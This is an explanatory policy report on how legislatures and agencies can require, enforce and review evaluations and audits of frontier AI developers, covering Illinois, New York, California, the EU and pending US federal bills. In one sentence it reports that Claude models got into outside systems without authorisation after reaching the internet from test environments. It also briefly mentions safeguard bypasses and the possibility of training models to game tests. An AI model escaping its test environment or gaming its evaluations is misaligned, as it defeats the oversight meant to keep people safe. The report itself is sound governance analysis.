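# Democratic oversight of AI: how public bodies can require, enforce and review evaluations and audits

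## AI evaluations, audits and the public bodies that can require them

Democratic oversight of AI is the effort by elected legislatures, and the public bodies answerable to them, to make AI companies test their systems, open their safety practices to outside examiners and fix what the examiners find. Most of it concerns frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. These companies already test their own models, and many let outsiders test them too. Many also publish a safety framework, which describes how the company assesses and limits severe risks such as help with weapons or loss of control over a model. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) reports that twelve companies had a framework in May 2025.

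When a company publishes a framework, hardly anyone outside the staff who carry it out knows whether the company follows it. Homewood and colleagues include governments, customers, rival firms, and the company's own board and senior managers among those who don't know. The laws and bills of 2025 and 2026 are meant to address this problem. They differ in the kind of check they require and in who can see the result.

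### One promise, three checks

Suppose a developer's framework contains a promise to test each new model, before release, for help with biological weapons.

An **evaluation** is a test of what an AI model can do, tends to do, or can be made to do. For example, evaluators might test whether a model would give real help to someone trying to make a dangerous pathogen. They might give it laboratory problems, try prompts designed to get around its refusals, and compare its answers with what a person could find using a search engine. Their findings describe one model, on one date, under the particular conditions they used.

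An audit is an independent examination of a developer or system against stated criteria, ending in a report. In a **compliance audit**, the criteria come from the law or the developer's own framework, and the auditor checks whether the developer met them. For example, the auditor might check whether the developer tested every model it released, including minor updates, and whether it did so before launch. Homewood and colleagues describe one method, which is to break the framework into separate controls and check each of them. For the biological weapons promise, that would mean matching the list of releases against dated test records, interviewing the people who ran the tests and perhaps inspecting the logs. An auditor can do all of this without judging whether the test was a good one.

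In an **adequacy assessment**, the examiner asks whether the developer's safeguards are good enough, and not only whether the developer followed them. This includes asking whether the test is hard enough to expose a dangerous model, whether the company set a sensible threshold for alarm, and whether the planned precautions would work if a model crossed it.

Compliance audits and adequacy assessments can easily produce different results for the same developer. A developer that gives every model the same undemanding biology test, on schedule and with complete paperwork, passes the compliance audit but should fail the adequacy assessment. The reverse applies to a developer that has an excellent test but skipped it for one rushed release. A reassuring evaluation result is not enough to establish either compliance or adequacy.

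The two examinations also use different standards. A compliance auditor often measures the developer against a document that the developer wrote, which gives a cautious company a reason to promise little. An adequacy assessor needs an external standard. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, includes both checks. Large developers would undergo a yearly compliance audit. The very largest would also have to hire an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body with a government licence, to judge whether their safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines acceptable as mitigation adequate to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Daniel King, of the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, describes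 the verifier's task as judging whether the framework would be adequate if the developer followed it properly. Under either description, somebody has to decide how much danger the public should bear for how much gain, which cannot be settled by laboratory tests.

Writers use these terms differently, sometimes confusingly. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) applies "evaluation" to organisations as well as models, and uses "verification" for confirming that a specific claim is true. Homewood and colleagues use "review" when the company submits voluntarily and mostly reserve "compliance audit" for legal obligations. In the FRONTIER Act, "assessment" means only an adequacy assessment.

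### The chain from voters to auditor

In principle, the authority to require an audit comes from voters, who elect the legislature that makes audits compulsory by statute. An agency supervises the companies under that statute, and an auditor examines them. If a company breaks the law, an attorney general (the government's chief lawyer) or the agency itself seeks a penalty, and a court reviews the case. A public audit office, such as the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), examines the agency and reports to the legislature. Political scientists call this a chain of delegation, in which each party hands a task to the next and relies on it to report how the task went. At any step, the party given the task can depart from what was asked or leave important information out of its report.

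Voters rarely give legislators precise instructions. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, cite a 2023 survey of 1,500 Californians in which 31% felt "worried" about generative AI and 17% "pessimistic", against 27% "optimistic" and 11% "excited". A legislator can tell from those figures that many people are uneasy, but not whether they want annual audits. Few voters then follow how the bills change. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that California lawmakers amended their bill in July 2025 to include a duty to retain an outside evaluator, then removed it before the final text. New York's legislators dropped a similar duty after fierce opposition. A legislature may have good reasons to drop a duty, and doing so by public vote is democratic. Still, someone who knew only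 that both states had passed AI safety laws could easily assume that those laws required outside checks.

Legislators cannot write test protocols, so they leave the details to an agency. The FRONTIER Act would give a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security 180 days to issue minimum requirements for safety frameworks and rules for licensing verifiers. The elected president appoints the Secretary of Commerce, who would in turn appoint the Under Secretary.

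The Illinois General Assembly will receive little information under its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which the governor signed in July 2026. From 2029, the state's emergency management agency must send legislators a yearly report containing anonymised, aggregated information about safety incidents, recommended changes to the act, and anything else the agency considers relevant. The act does not list audit results among the required contents. The FRONTIER Act's yearly incident report to Congress is similar. A legislator who relied on either report could learn how many incidents officials had reviewed, but would have to search developers' websites to find out which of them had failed an audit.

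In Illinois, the developer chooses and pays the auditor, and the agency has no part in the choice. The FRONTIER Act would give the Under Secretary more control through the power to grant and revoke licences, although developers would still hire their own verifier. Less obviously, a private organisation would decide how to turn Congress's phrase about benefits outweighing risks into numbers, because each applicant for a licence proposes its own benchmarks and methods. The Under Secretary then decides whether they are adequate. King counts this as a strength because methods can change with the technology without a new statute. That is a fair point, but the arrangement also makes the official who approves the methods far more important than the statute's wording suggests.

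An auditor depends on what the developer shows it. Brundage and colleagues observe that where no law requires access, companies grant it through individually negotiated contracts and can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the auditor's work. The Illinois act entitles auditors to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, but it lets the developer restrict note-taking and copying and require auditors to read documents on its premises.

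If the Illinois auditor finds that the developer skipped the biological weapons test for one model, it records a material deviation in its report to the developer. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy, and to send the redacted copy to the agency and the attorney general. The developer makes the redactions itself and must describe and justify them, as far as secrecy permits, on grounds such as trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety. Details of weapons testing fit the public safety ground well, so an official might learn that a deviation occurred but not which model it concerned. If an unredacted copy reaches the agency, the state's freedom-of-information law exempts it from disclosure.

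Under the federal bill, less information would be lost at this stage. A developer that redacted its compliance audit would have to give the Under Secretary an unredacted copy. The verifier would send its adequacy report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not edit it first.

Even when officials know of a breach, enforcement depends on their decision to act. Under the Illinois General Assembly's engrossed text, an earlier version of the act, only the attorney general, not private citizens, can sue over a missing audit or a violated framework. If the attorney general declines, the case goes no further. The FRONTIER Act would let both the U.S. attorney general and state attorneys general who opt in bring cases, so a state could act if the federal government did not.

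Of the bodies involved, only the public audit office has the job of reviewing the others. The FRONTIER Act would require the head of GAO to report to Congress each year on the market for verifiers and on their independence from the AI industry. This would give Congress an account that did not come from the agency, but the report would not have to cover the Under Secretary's own decisions about verifiers.

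### What makes oversight democratic

Four conditions separate democratic oversight from expert checking in general:

- **Public mandate:** an elected legislature, or a body acting under its statute, decided that the check should happen.
- **Answerable officials:** identifiable people must explain what they did with the result, to someone who can overrule or remove them.
- **Published reasons:** outsiders can read why officials decided as they did.
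- **Contestation:** those whom the decision affects can challenge it before a body with the power to change it.

The emergency power in the FRONTIER Act shows how a law might meet these conditions. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model on finding an imminent catastrophic risk. Every order would have to state its basis and the conditions for lifting it, and would be sent to Congress. A final order would also need a written finding. The developer could demand a hearing, where the Secretary would bear the burden of justifying the order, and could then go to federal court. But the summary describes no similar process for residents who believe the Secretary should have issued an order and did not.

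A technically good audit can lack all four. Suppose the developer in the running example hires the world's best biosecurity testers under a private contract. It gives them a version of the model that does not refuse requests, the full test records and free access to staff. They correctly conclude that the company's testing is sound. But no legislature asked for this work, and no official has to explain what should follow from it. The contract keeps the reasoning confidential. A public health officer who thinks the threshold for alarm is too high has nowhere to raise the objection. The developer can also choose not to renew the contract next year.

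Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels for audits, which measure how far a finding can be believed. The lowest matches the best of current practice. At the highest, which is not yet feasible, auditors could rule out materially significant deception by the company. Even an audit at the highest level would not determine who may act on its findings or who must answer for ignoring them. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They present auditing as a complement to regulation and recommend an "auditor of auditors" whose standards would need final government approval.

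Public oversight matters even when an audit is correct, because someone has to set the standard the audit applies. Experts can estimate how much a model would help someone build a weapon, but the people who would bear that risk should decide whether it is worth running, and most of them do not work at the company developing the model.

The serious disagreements about democratic procedure concern its drawbacks. Brundage and colleagues favour private auditors partly because governments may lack the expertise and agility to audit alone. They also accept that many safety details should stay confidential, and a full account of how a company screens for weapons knowledge could help someone evade the screen. Published reasons will therefore often be incomplete, which makes it more important that a public officer sees the whole file.

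Speed is harder to reconcile with democratic control. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises providers of general-purpose models, can bring a smaller model under the EU's strictest duties by designating it directly. An abandoned provision of the California bill would have required the attorney general to report to the legislature and wait for a new statute. CSIS describes the Californian route as potentially much longer, "albeit more democratic". New models arrive every few months, so waiting for legislation could easily have the same effect as making no decision. An agency decision with published reasons and a right of appeal would probably keep most of the democratic value with far less delay.

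### The main instruments in December 2026

Compulsory outside checks remain rare. The EU AI Act does not mandate third-party evaluations, though its accompanying voluntary code of practice calls for them, with exceptions (CSIS). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes California, New York and Illinois as sharing the same core regulatory template. Of the three, only Illinois added an audit requirement, making it the first state to require independent safety audits of frontier models, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Virginia has ordered a study of independent verification organisations (DLA Piper, 2026).

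At the federal level there are only bills. The FRONTIER Act has been referred to House committees (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). The House Science Committee has advanced another bill, which would write into law the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). A third would forbid companies to deploy the most advanced systems unless they take part in a federal testing programme (LegisLetter, *S. 2938*). *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on 17 September that none of those eleven had reached the House floor.

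| Instrument | Status and date | Source |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Law, enacted June 2024 | CSIS |
| California S.B. 53 | Law, signed September 2025 | CSIS |
| New York RAISE Act | Law, signed December 2025, later amended | CSIS; Davis Wright Tremaine |
| Illinois SB 315 | Law, signed 6 July 2026, in effect from 1 January 2027 | Morrison Foerster |
| US Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) | Senate bill of 2025 | LegisLetter |
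| US bill to establish CAISI in law | Advanced by House Science panel, 25 June 2026 | Roll Call |
| US FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Referred to House committees, 23 July 2026 | LegiScan |

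## Choosing the legal basis: voluntary agreements, purchasing conditions and statutes

The US government has tested frontier models since 2024 with the developers' agreement, although no federal statute requires developers to take part. A public body that wants a model tested can ask for consent, make testing a condition of purchase, interpret an existing power broadly, or wait for a legislature to pass a law. This choice largely determines what the body can do if a developer refuses.

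| Route | What officials can demand | If the developer refuses | Time to set up | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary agreement | Whatever the developer will sign | No legal penalty | Weeks or months | Either side loses interest |
| Purchasing condition | Tests of the product on sale | Lost government sales | As long as it takes to rewrite contracts | A new purchasing policy |
| Existing power, such as export controls | Whatever the older law allows | Penalties under that law | Days | A second order, or a court ruling |
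| New statute | What the legislature writes into it | Fines, orders or a blocked release | Often years | Repeal, amendment or a court ruling |

### Voluntary agreements

CAISI signed its first testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute. According to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*, CAISI has since renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed on 5 May 2026. The new agreements cover evaluations before and after release, as well as research on AI security.

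Under the terms in Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026), developers "may" supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed, so the decision is theirs. Evaluators need such versions because an ordinary model refuses many dangerous requests, and they learn little from a refusal about what the model could do for someone who stole its weights or found a way past its training. In practice the labs do provide these versions, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*, and by May CAISI had run more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models.

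That is a respectable output for a scheme with no legal force. But CAISI evaluates models and does not check whether companies follow their own safety frameworks. Meta was not among the five developers with agreements in May, and no law required it to sign one.

The UK AI Security Institute, which ministers set up in 2023 inside a government department, also relies on consent. In late 2024, it and its US counterpart together tested a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release. The UK institute has less bargaining power than CAISI because most of the companies whose models it wants to see are American, and Britain has less to offer or threaten them with.

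President Trump tried to turn early access into a standing procedure with Executive Order 14409, which he signed on 2 June 2026. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave several agencies 60 days to design the procedure. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified benchmark of hacking ability. A developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners. Only cyber capabilities count towards the threshold, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but wrote mediocre attack code would fall outside the procedure.

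The administration came close to its deadline. Officials went through a draft of the evaluation framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others on 4 August and finished it that month, but did not publish it. Forlini (2026) reported in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that only companies that might take part would learn the details. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

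Five senators had already complained in a letter of opaque standards and unpredictable decisions (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). In *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026), advocacy groups asked the president to release the document. Representative Trahan, co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, told Nolan that AI governance "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned" (*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, 2026). Nolan quotes another critic, who called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime".

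Keeping the benchmark secret is defensible, since developers could train models to do well or badly on test questions they had seen. The case for keeping the procedure secret is much weaker. A small developer needs to know who decides whether its model is covered and how officials choose the partners who get the model first. If the procedure is secret, outsiders can't tell whether a rival received better treatment, and Congress has little to review.

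On 29 September, leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA made a further voluntary promise by signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Under the accord, companies should have internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives the findings (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The external examiner should assess whether the controls are working, not only whether the company followed its procedures. On paper, this makes the accord more demanding than some of the state laws. But the findings go to the company's own board, and a signatory that skipped the audit would not break any law. Trump described the accord as morally binding, while telling reporters that AI firms should police themselves.

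### Purchasing conditions

Governments buy a great deal of software, and they can refuse to buy untested models. This mostly requires new contract terms rather than a new law. In its blueprint for federal AI rules, OpenAI has proposed a "procurement gate" of this kind, which would make government purchases conditional on the developer passing certain checks.

According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the gate relies on methods and documents that do not exist yet, including evaluation methods for severe risks. An agency could put "has passed a severe-risk evaluation" into its next tender anyway, but each bidder would choose its own test, and officials would have no good way to compare the results. Statutes have the same problem, but a legislature can at least order an agency to write the missing standard first.

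Governments can also use their purchasing power to push a developer towards less caution. In February 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* recounts that the company had refused to loosen contract terms barring the models' use for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, the first time it had applied that designation to a US company. Lawfare calls the step "legally dubious", and Anthropic asked a federal appeals court for a stay. Although the dispute was not about testing, it shows how quickly an administration can use its purchasing power to put pressure on a developer for purposes that no legislature has approved.

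It also shows the limits of the threat. Anthropic went on releasing models, and by June it had customers for them at home and abroad. A large developer can survive without government sales, and a small one may never have had any. Purchasing conditions also do not cover foreign companies that publish their model weights for anyone to download, or models that a developer uses only internally. They work best as a supplement, for the systems that public bodies themselves depend on.

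### Export controls on Anthropic's models

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the voluntary order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could have access to two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the requirement covered foreigners anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's own employees in the United States. Anthropic said it could not block only foreigners at short notice, so it switched both models off for everybody.

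Officials acted because researchers had reportedly found a way past the models' safeguards, which gave access to the models' full ability to find and exploit software flaws. The findings came from Amazon, according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. Anthropic replied that less capable models could do similar things, and that applying the same standard to everyone "would essentially halt all new model deployments". The objection has merit, because if researchers can get past most models' safeguards with enough effort, a rule against any known bypass would stop most releases. A workable rule has to specify how serious a bypass must be, and the Commerce Department had not published such a rule.

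The department used an "is informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it now needs an export licence. According to Lawfare, such a letter takes effect immediately, without the public notice and comment that normally precede a new regulation. Officials cited two legal grounds. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other allows a licence requirement where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

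Both grounds relied on a strained reading of Commerce's powers. Commerce had to treat a customer's remote use of a model as an export of the technology, although its own advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 had taken the opposite view of remote access to cloud software. Mayer Brown adds that a bill pending in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that it did not already have it. The military intelligence ground concerns particular countries, yet the letter covered foreign persons everywhere.

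Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* focuses on the word "release". Under export rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. But someone who types a prompt into Fable never sees its weights, architecture or source code. The government's best answer is that a determined foreign lab might extract part of the technology through distillation, by sending the model huge numbers of questions and training its own model on the replies. However, the rules do not treat giving compiled software to a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though an engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. The article calls the directive's legal backing "novel and uncertain", which seems about right, and argues that the president's sanctions powers would not have been a better legal basis.

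The restrictions lasted eighteen days. On 23 June a customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the Commerce Department had exceeded its authority. On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners from the requirement for Mythos, and on 30 June Commerce lifted the controls on both models after a review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

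The letter was an indirect way of getting models tested. Export law let officials stop access, but it gave them no test to apply and no right to inspect Anthropic's safety records. The power to stop access did give them leverage. Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington within days. *Trump administration partially lifts export ban on Anthropic's most advanced AI model* (Ruwitch and Simon, 2026) reports that OpenAI, which had received no such letter, agreed to let the administration screen the users of its new model. In *License to model* (2026), HSF Kramer asks how voluntary the pre-release review can be after that. A developer that has watched a competitor lose its whole market overnight will probably not feel free to refuse the review.

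The directive had an effect similar to mandatory preclearance, but Executive Order 14409 had not ruled out such a regime. R Street claims that it had, and calls the directive a regime of that kind. Section 3(c) of the order provides only that nothing *in that section* authorises a licensing requirement, and section 5 leaves agencies' existing legal powers untouched. Companies that took the order as a promise against compulsory review therefore misread it.

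The episode does badly by the tests of democratic oversight. Congress passed the export statute, so the action had some democratic mandate, but that mandate hardly extended to switching off a chatbot. The letter was secret until Bloomberg published it four days later, and it did not explain which military intelligence uses the models made possible. Affected customers could at least go to court. Supporters of the action can fairly reply that the danger looked urgent and that no better tool existed, but the lack of a better tool is a reason to write a law that provides one.

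### Statutes: approval before release or audit afterwards

A statute can compel an unwilling developer to cooperate. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a Senate bill sponsored by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would make federal testing a condition of deployment. The Department of Energy would run the tests and would have 90 days from enactment to set up the programme, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The bill covers systems trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and a developer that refused would face fines of at least $1 million a day, according to LegisLetter. A year of minimum fines would equal nearly three quarters of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million, but less than 1% for one that takes in $50 billion. The larger company might pay the fines rather than comply.

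Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act would require developers to hand over covered models for testing, but they would not need approval to release them or have to fix the problems testers found. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* quotes the bill as saying that the NSA's director would share guidance to "inform voluntary vendor actions". The Act would close the biggest gap in the CAISI agreements, which is that developers can choose not to take part. It would also put officials in an awkward position if they found something alarming and the company released the model anyway.

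Senators negotiating a broader bill in September discussed a duty of care. The commerce secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). The draft would also let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). The American AI Security Act, which reached Congress on 18 September, also contains mandatory requirements (Mills, *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*, 2026).

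The yearly compliance audits in the FRONTIER Act and the Illinois law check past conduct. An auditor might discover in December that a developer skipped its biological weapons test in February. By then, millions of people could have used the model and two successors could have replaced it. Requiring approval before release avoids this, because the developer cannot earn money from the model until the test is done. But officials need an agreed test and enough people to run it, or every launch will be delayed. They also share the blame for whatever they approve, which could make them too slow to approve models or too eager to defend the safety of those they have already passed.

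Approval tied to market release can come too late, because models can do dangerous things before then. Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which Claude models got into outside systems without authorisation after reaching the internet from test environments, and Mascellino notes that OpenAI and Meta have also reported testing incidents. A licence to sell would not have prevented these. Partly for this reason, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups call, in a letter to Senate leaders, for examination before companies deploy models, whether internally or externally. An auditor with access to a year of internal records would have some chance of finding such incidents, while an evaluator given a finished model for 30 days would have very little. A sensible statute would therefore probably include both kinds of check and reserve prior approval for the few models whose failure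 could do the most damage.

The power to require tests does not by itself make oversight democratic. China has had that power since 2023, and its system for making companies submit to tests is well ahead of anything the US federal government has. Companies in China must complete a security assessment and file with the authorities before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. The rules cover concerns such as discrimination and privacy, but they also require content to uphold "core socialist values", so a model can fail for answering a political question candidly. The regulator publishes lists of registered services, but Chinese citizens cannot vote out the government that sets the criteria, and developers have little prospect of overturning them in an independent court.

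### Federal law and the states

In the United States, people also dispute which level of government may pass such a statute. Many in the industry want Congress, which has not passed one, to displace the laws that state legislatures have passed, which lawyers call preemption. A first attempt failed in 2025, when senators voted 99–1 to remove a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Andrews's *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through* describes a last attempt to rescue the moratorium by shortening it to five years and exempting some laws, such as those on children's online safety. The deal collapsed when Senator Marsha Blackburn, who had co-written it, withdrew.

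Trump then tried to act without Congress. In December 2025 he signed an order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In the same order, he sought to make some federal broadband money depend on a state's AI rules. A president cannot repeal a state statute by order, so the order's effect depends on how judges rule and how much a state needs the money. The Justice Department has since joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, according to Pillsbury (2026).

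In June 2026 Representatives Obernolte and Trahan published a draft Great American AI Act, which would have overridden certain state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In return, developers with revenue above $500 million would have had to publish safety frameworks, and safety reports before each new frontier model. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports opposition from both left and right, and quotes Representative Chip Roy, a conservative Republican, calling preemption a "non-starter". The Senate draft of September would also override state AI laws, according to Stan.

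The usual argument for a single national rule is that companies cannot follow fifty different state rules. There is also a democratic argument, which may be better. A developer will not train a separate model for one state, so in practice the strictest state sets the rule for the whole country, including for people who cannot vote there. National security is also mainly a federal responsibility, and no state agency can run classified tests of a model's hacking ability.

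Supporters of a federal minimum want Congress to set baseline requirements that states can exceed. In the September letter, signatories including Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and Public Citizen warn Congress not to trade strong state laws for weaker federal standards. CSIS describes the states as "laboratories of democracy" trying out different approaches, and this variety could be informative because nobody yet knows which kind of frontier audit works. If Congress passed a three-year freeze in 2027 that covered the Illinois audit duty, the country's first experiment with compulsory frontier audits would stop when it had barely begun.

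The patchwork argument is weaker than it sounds for frontier safety. The California, New York and Illinois laws overlap so much that a company that can comply with the Illinois law already does most of what the other two require. The argument is stronger for laws on discrimination or chatbots, where states have taken different approaches, but Congress could deal with those separately.

Much therefore depends on what Congress would put in place of the state laws, and when. A federal audit duty at least as strong as Illinois's would make the state version largely redundant. But writing the first rules under the FRONTIER Act would take months, and licensing the verifiers would take longer. If state duties lapsed on the day the president signed a bill, developers could go a year or more with no audit requirement. Congress could avoid this by keeping each state duty in force until the matching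 federal one took effect. It could also set a single standard and let the states help enforce it, as the FRONTIER Act would.

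## Writing the audit requirement: who is covered and what must be shown

A statute that requires audits must define which companies need one and what standard auditors will apply. Legislators have mostly copied each other on coverage. New York started with quite different definitions from California's but adopted California's within months, as Botero and Zweifel-Keegan recount in *The new frontier*. Illinois then adopted nearly the same thresholds. Drafters disagree much more about what an auditor should have to find.

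### Coverage thresholds

The Illinois act applies to companies that train a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. It requires audits only of "large" frontier developers, those whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) says that New York's matching definitions exclude companies that only use another developer's model or build products on it. A hospital that buys access to a chatbot therefore has no obligations under the New York law.

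The FRONTIER Act has the same computing threshold but also takes into account a developer's total spending on AI over three years. Article 51 of the EU AI Act sets a computing threshold ten times lower and has no revenue test. Models above that threshold are presumed to pose "systemic risk", roughly a risk of large-scale harm across the EU, but developers can contest this.

| Rule | Computing power | Money | Outside check |
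|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, large developer | Over 10^26 operations | Revenue over $500 million last calendar year | Yearly compliance audit |
| FRONTIER Act, large developer | Over 10^26 | Over 36 months, revenue over $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | Yearly compliance audit |
| FRONTIER Act, very large developer | Over 10^26 | Over 36 months, revenue over $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion | The audit, plus an adequacy report at least every six months |
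| EU AI Act, systemic risk | Over 10^25 | None | External evaluators, if the developer signs the code of practice |

The rules all cover the largest AI developers but differ on which others they cover. A laboratory that had spent $4 billion in three years on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but sold only $200 million of services last year, would need an audit under the federal bill but not in Illinois. The reverse would be true of a conglomerate with $10 billion in sales that had trained one such model for $600 million. Only the EU's rules would apply to a software company whose largest model took 5 × 10^25 operations to train.

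A laboratory with $5 billion from investors and nothing on sale would escape both audits, because the FRONTIER Act requires a developer to meet the revenue test as well as the spending test. That seems a mistake. Legislators have good reason to spare small firms the cost of an audit, but a company that can spend $5 billion can afford one, and having no customers doesn't make its model safer. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), as the legislature passed it in June 2025, avoided this problem by covering developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing for frontier models, whatever their sales. The 2026 amendment replaced that test with a revenue test.

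### Efficient training and avoidance

A computing threshold is practical because a developer knows before training starts whether its model will exceed it. A threshold based on dangerous abilities would be closer to what legislators care about, but officials would have to test every model, including those the law does not entitle them to test, to find out which ones it covers.

The number goes out of date as training methods improve. If training a model to a certain level of hacking ability takes 3 × 10^26 operations this year, and better methods halve the requirement every year, the same ability will take 0.75 × 10^26 in two years. A company could then reach it without becoming a frontier developer under Illinois's definition. It could get there sooner by distillation, which uses a larger model's answers to train a smaller one. The definition counts the original training run and the developer's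 later modifications, but it does not mention the computing that went into the larger model. New York's 2025 version covered any model distilled from a frontier model if the computing for the smaller one cost more than $5 million, but that clause has also gone.

The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary raise the compute threshold but not lower it. Yet the bill directs the Under Secretary to consider advances in "algorithmic and hardware efficiency" when setting the threshold, and those advances are mostly a reason to lower it, because they reduce the computation needed to train an equally capable model. Drafters may have wanted to stop an agency from extending its own reach to small companies, and the bill's dollar amounts do need to rise with inflation. But if a dangerous model could be trained with only 5 × 10^25 operations in 2029, the Under Secretary could not lower the threshold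 to cover it unless Congress changed the law.

California's law requires officials to review its definitions every year and, according to ZwillGen, recommends that future legislation not rely on computing power alone. The EU's AI Office can already bring a smaller model under the rules by designating it. A similar power in an American statute would cover most of the cases that a fixed computing threshold misses, as long as officials had to publish their reasons and the developer could appeal.

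Crude ways of avoiding coverage are harder. A developer cannot stay below the threshold by splitting training into stages, because the American definitions count later fine-tuning as part of the original run. Moving the model to a subsidiary does not work in Illinois either, because affiliates' revenue counts whether control is direct or indirect. The July draft of the federal bill mentions only control "through an intermediary", which looks like a drafting error. The bill counts spending however a company books it, so calling a training run a long-term investment would not help.

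Timing is the easier loophole. In Illinois, a company with no sales in 2028 and $3 billion in 2029 becomes a large developer only on 1 January 2030, and its audit duty begins 90 days later. The federal bill would instead recalculate the totals on the first day of every month.

### Compliance or adequacy

The drafter also has to decide whether the auditor will check that the developer follows its own framework, that it meets minimum requirements written by officials, or that its safeguards are adequate.

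Suppose a developer commits in its framework to giving each model 50 hacking exercises before release, allowing one attempt at each, and to "consider further safeguards" if the model solves more than half. In March, staff run the exercises as described, and the model solves 15. They file the results, and the company releases the model a week later.

A compliance auditor compares the framework with the dated results and the release date, and finds no deviation. The developer passes.

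With an official minimum, the developer would pass again if the regulation required only that every framework contain a threshold for hacking ability, but would fail if it required testers to allow repeated attempts. The effect of a minimum requirement therefore depends on how well officials know what to require.

An adequacy assessor would first consider that attackers try more than once. If the model has a 30% chance of solving each exercise on any attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 1 − 0.7^10, or about 97%. It would then solve about 49 of the 50 exercises, far above the developer's own threshold. The real figure could be lower, because the model might always solve the same 15 exercises and never the others, so the assessor has to run the test again to check. The assessor would also note that crossing the threshold commits the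 company only to considering the result. If the repeated test confirms the high score and no other safeguard makes up for it, the developer fails, and the assessor recommends a harder test and a threshold that triggers specific precautions.

A compliance audit can also make a more careful developer look worse than a less careful one. A developer that promised ten attempts and ran nine has a deviation on its record, even though it ran more than a developer that promised one, ran it and got a clean report. A company can weaken its framework during the year. The Illinois act requires it to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of the change, but does not require anyone to approve the new version.

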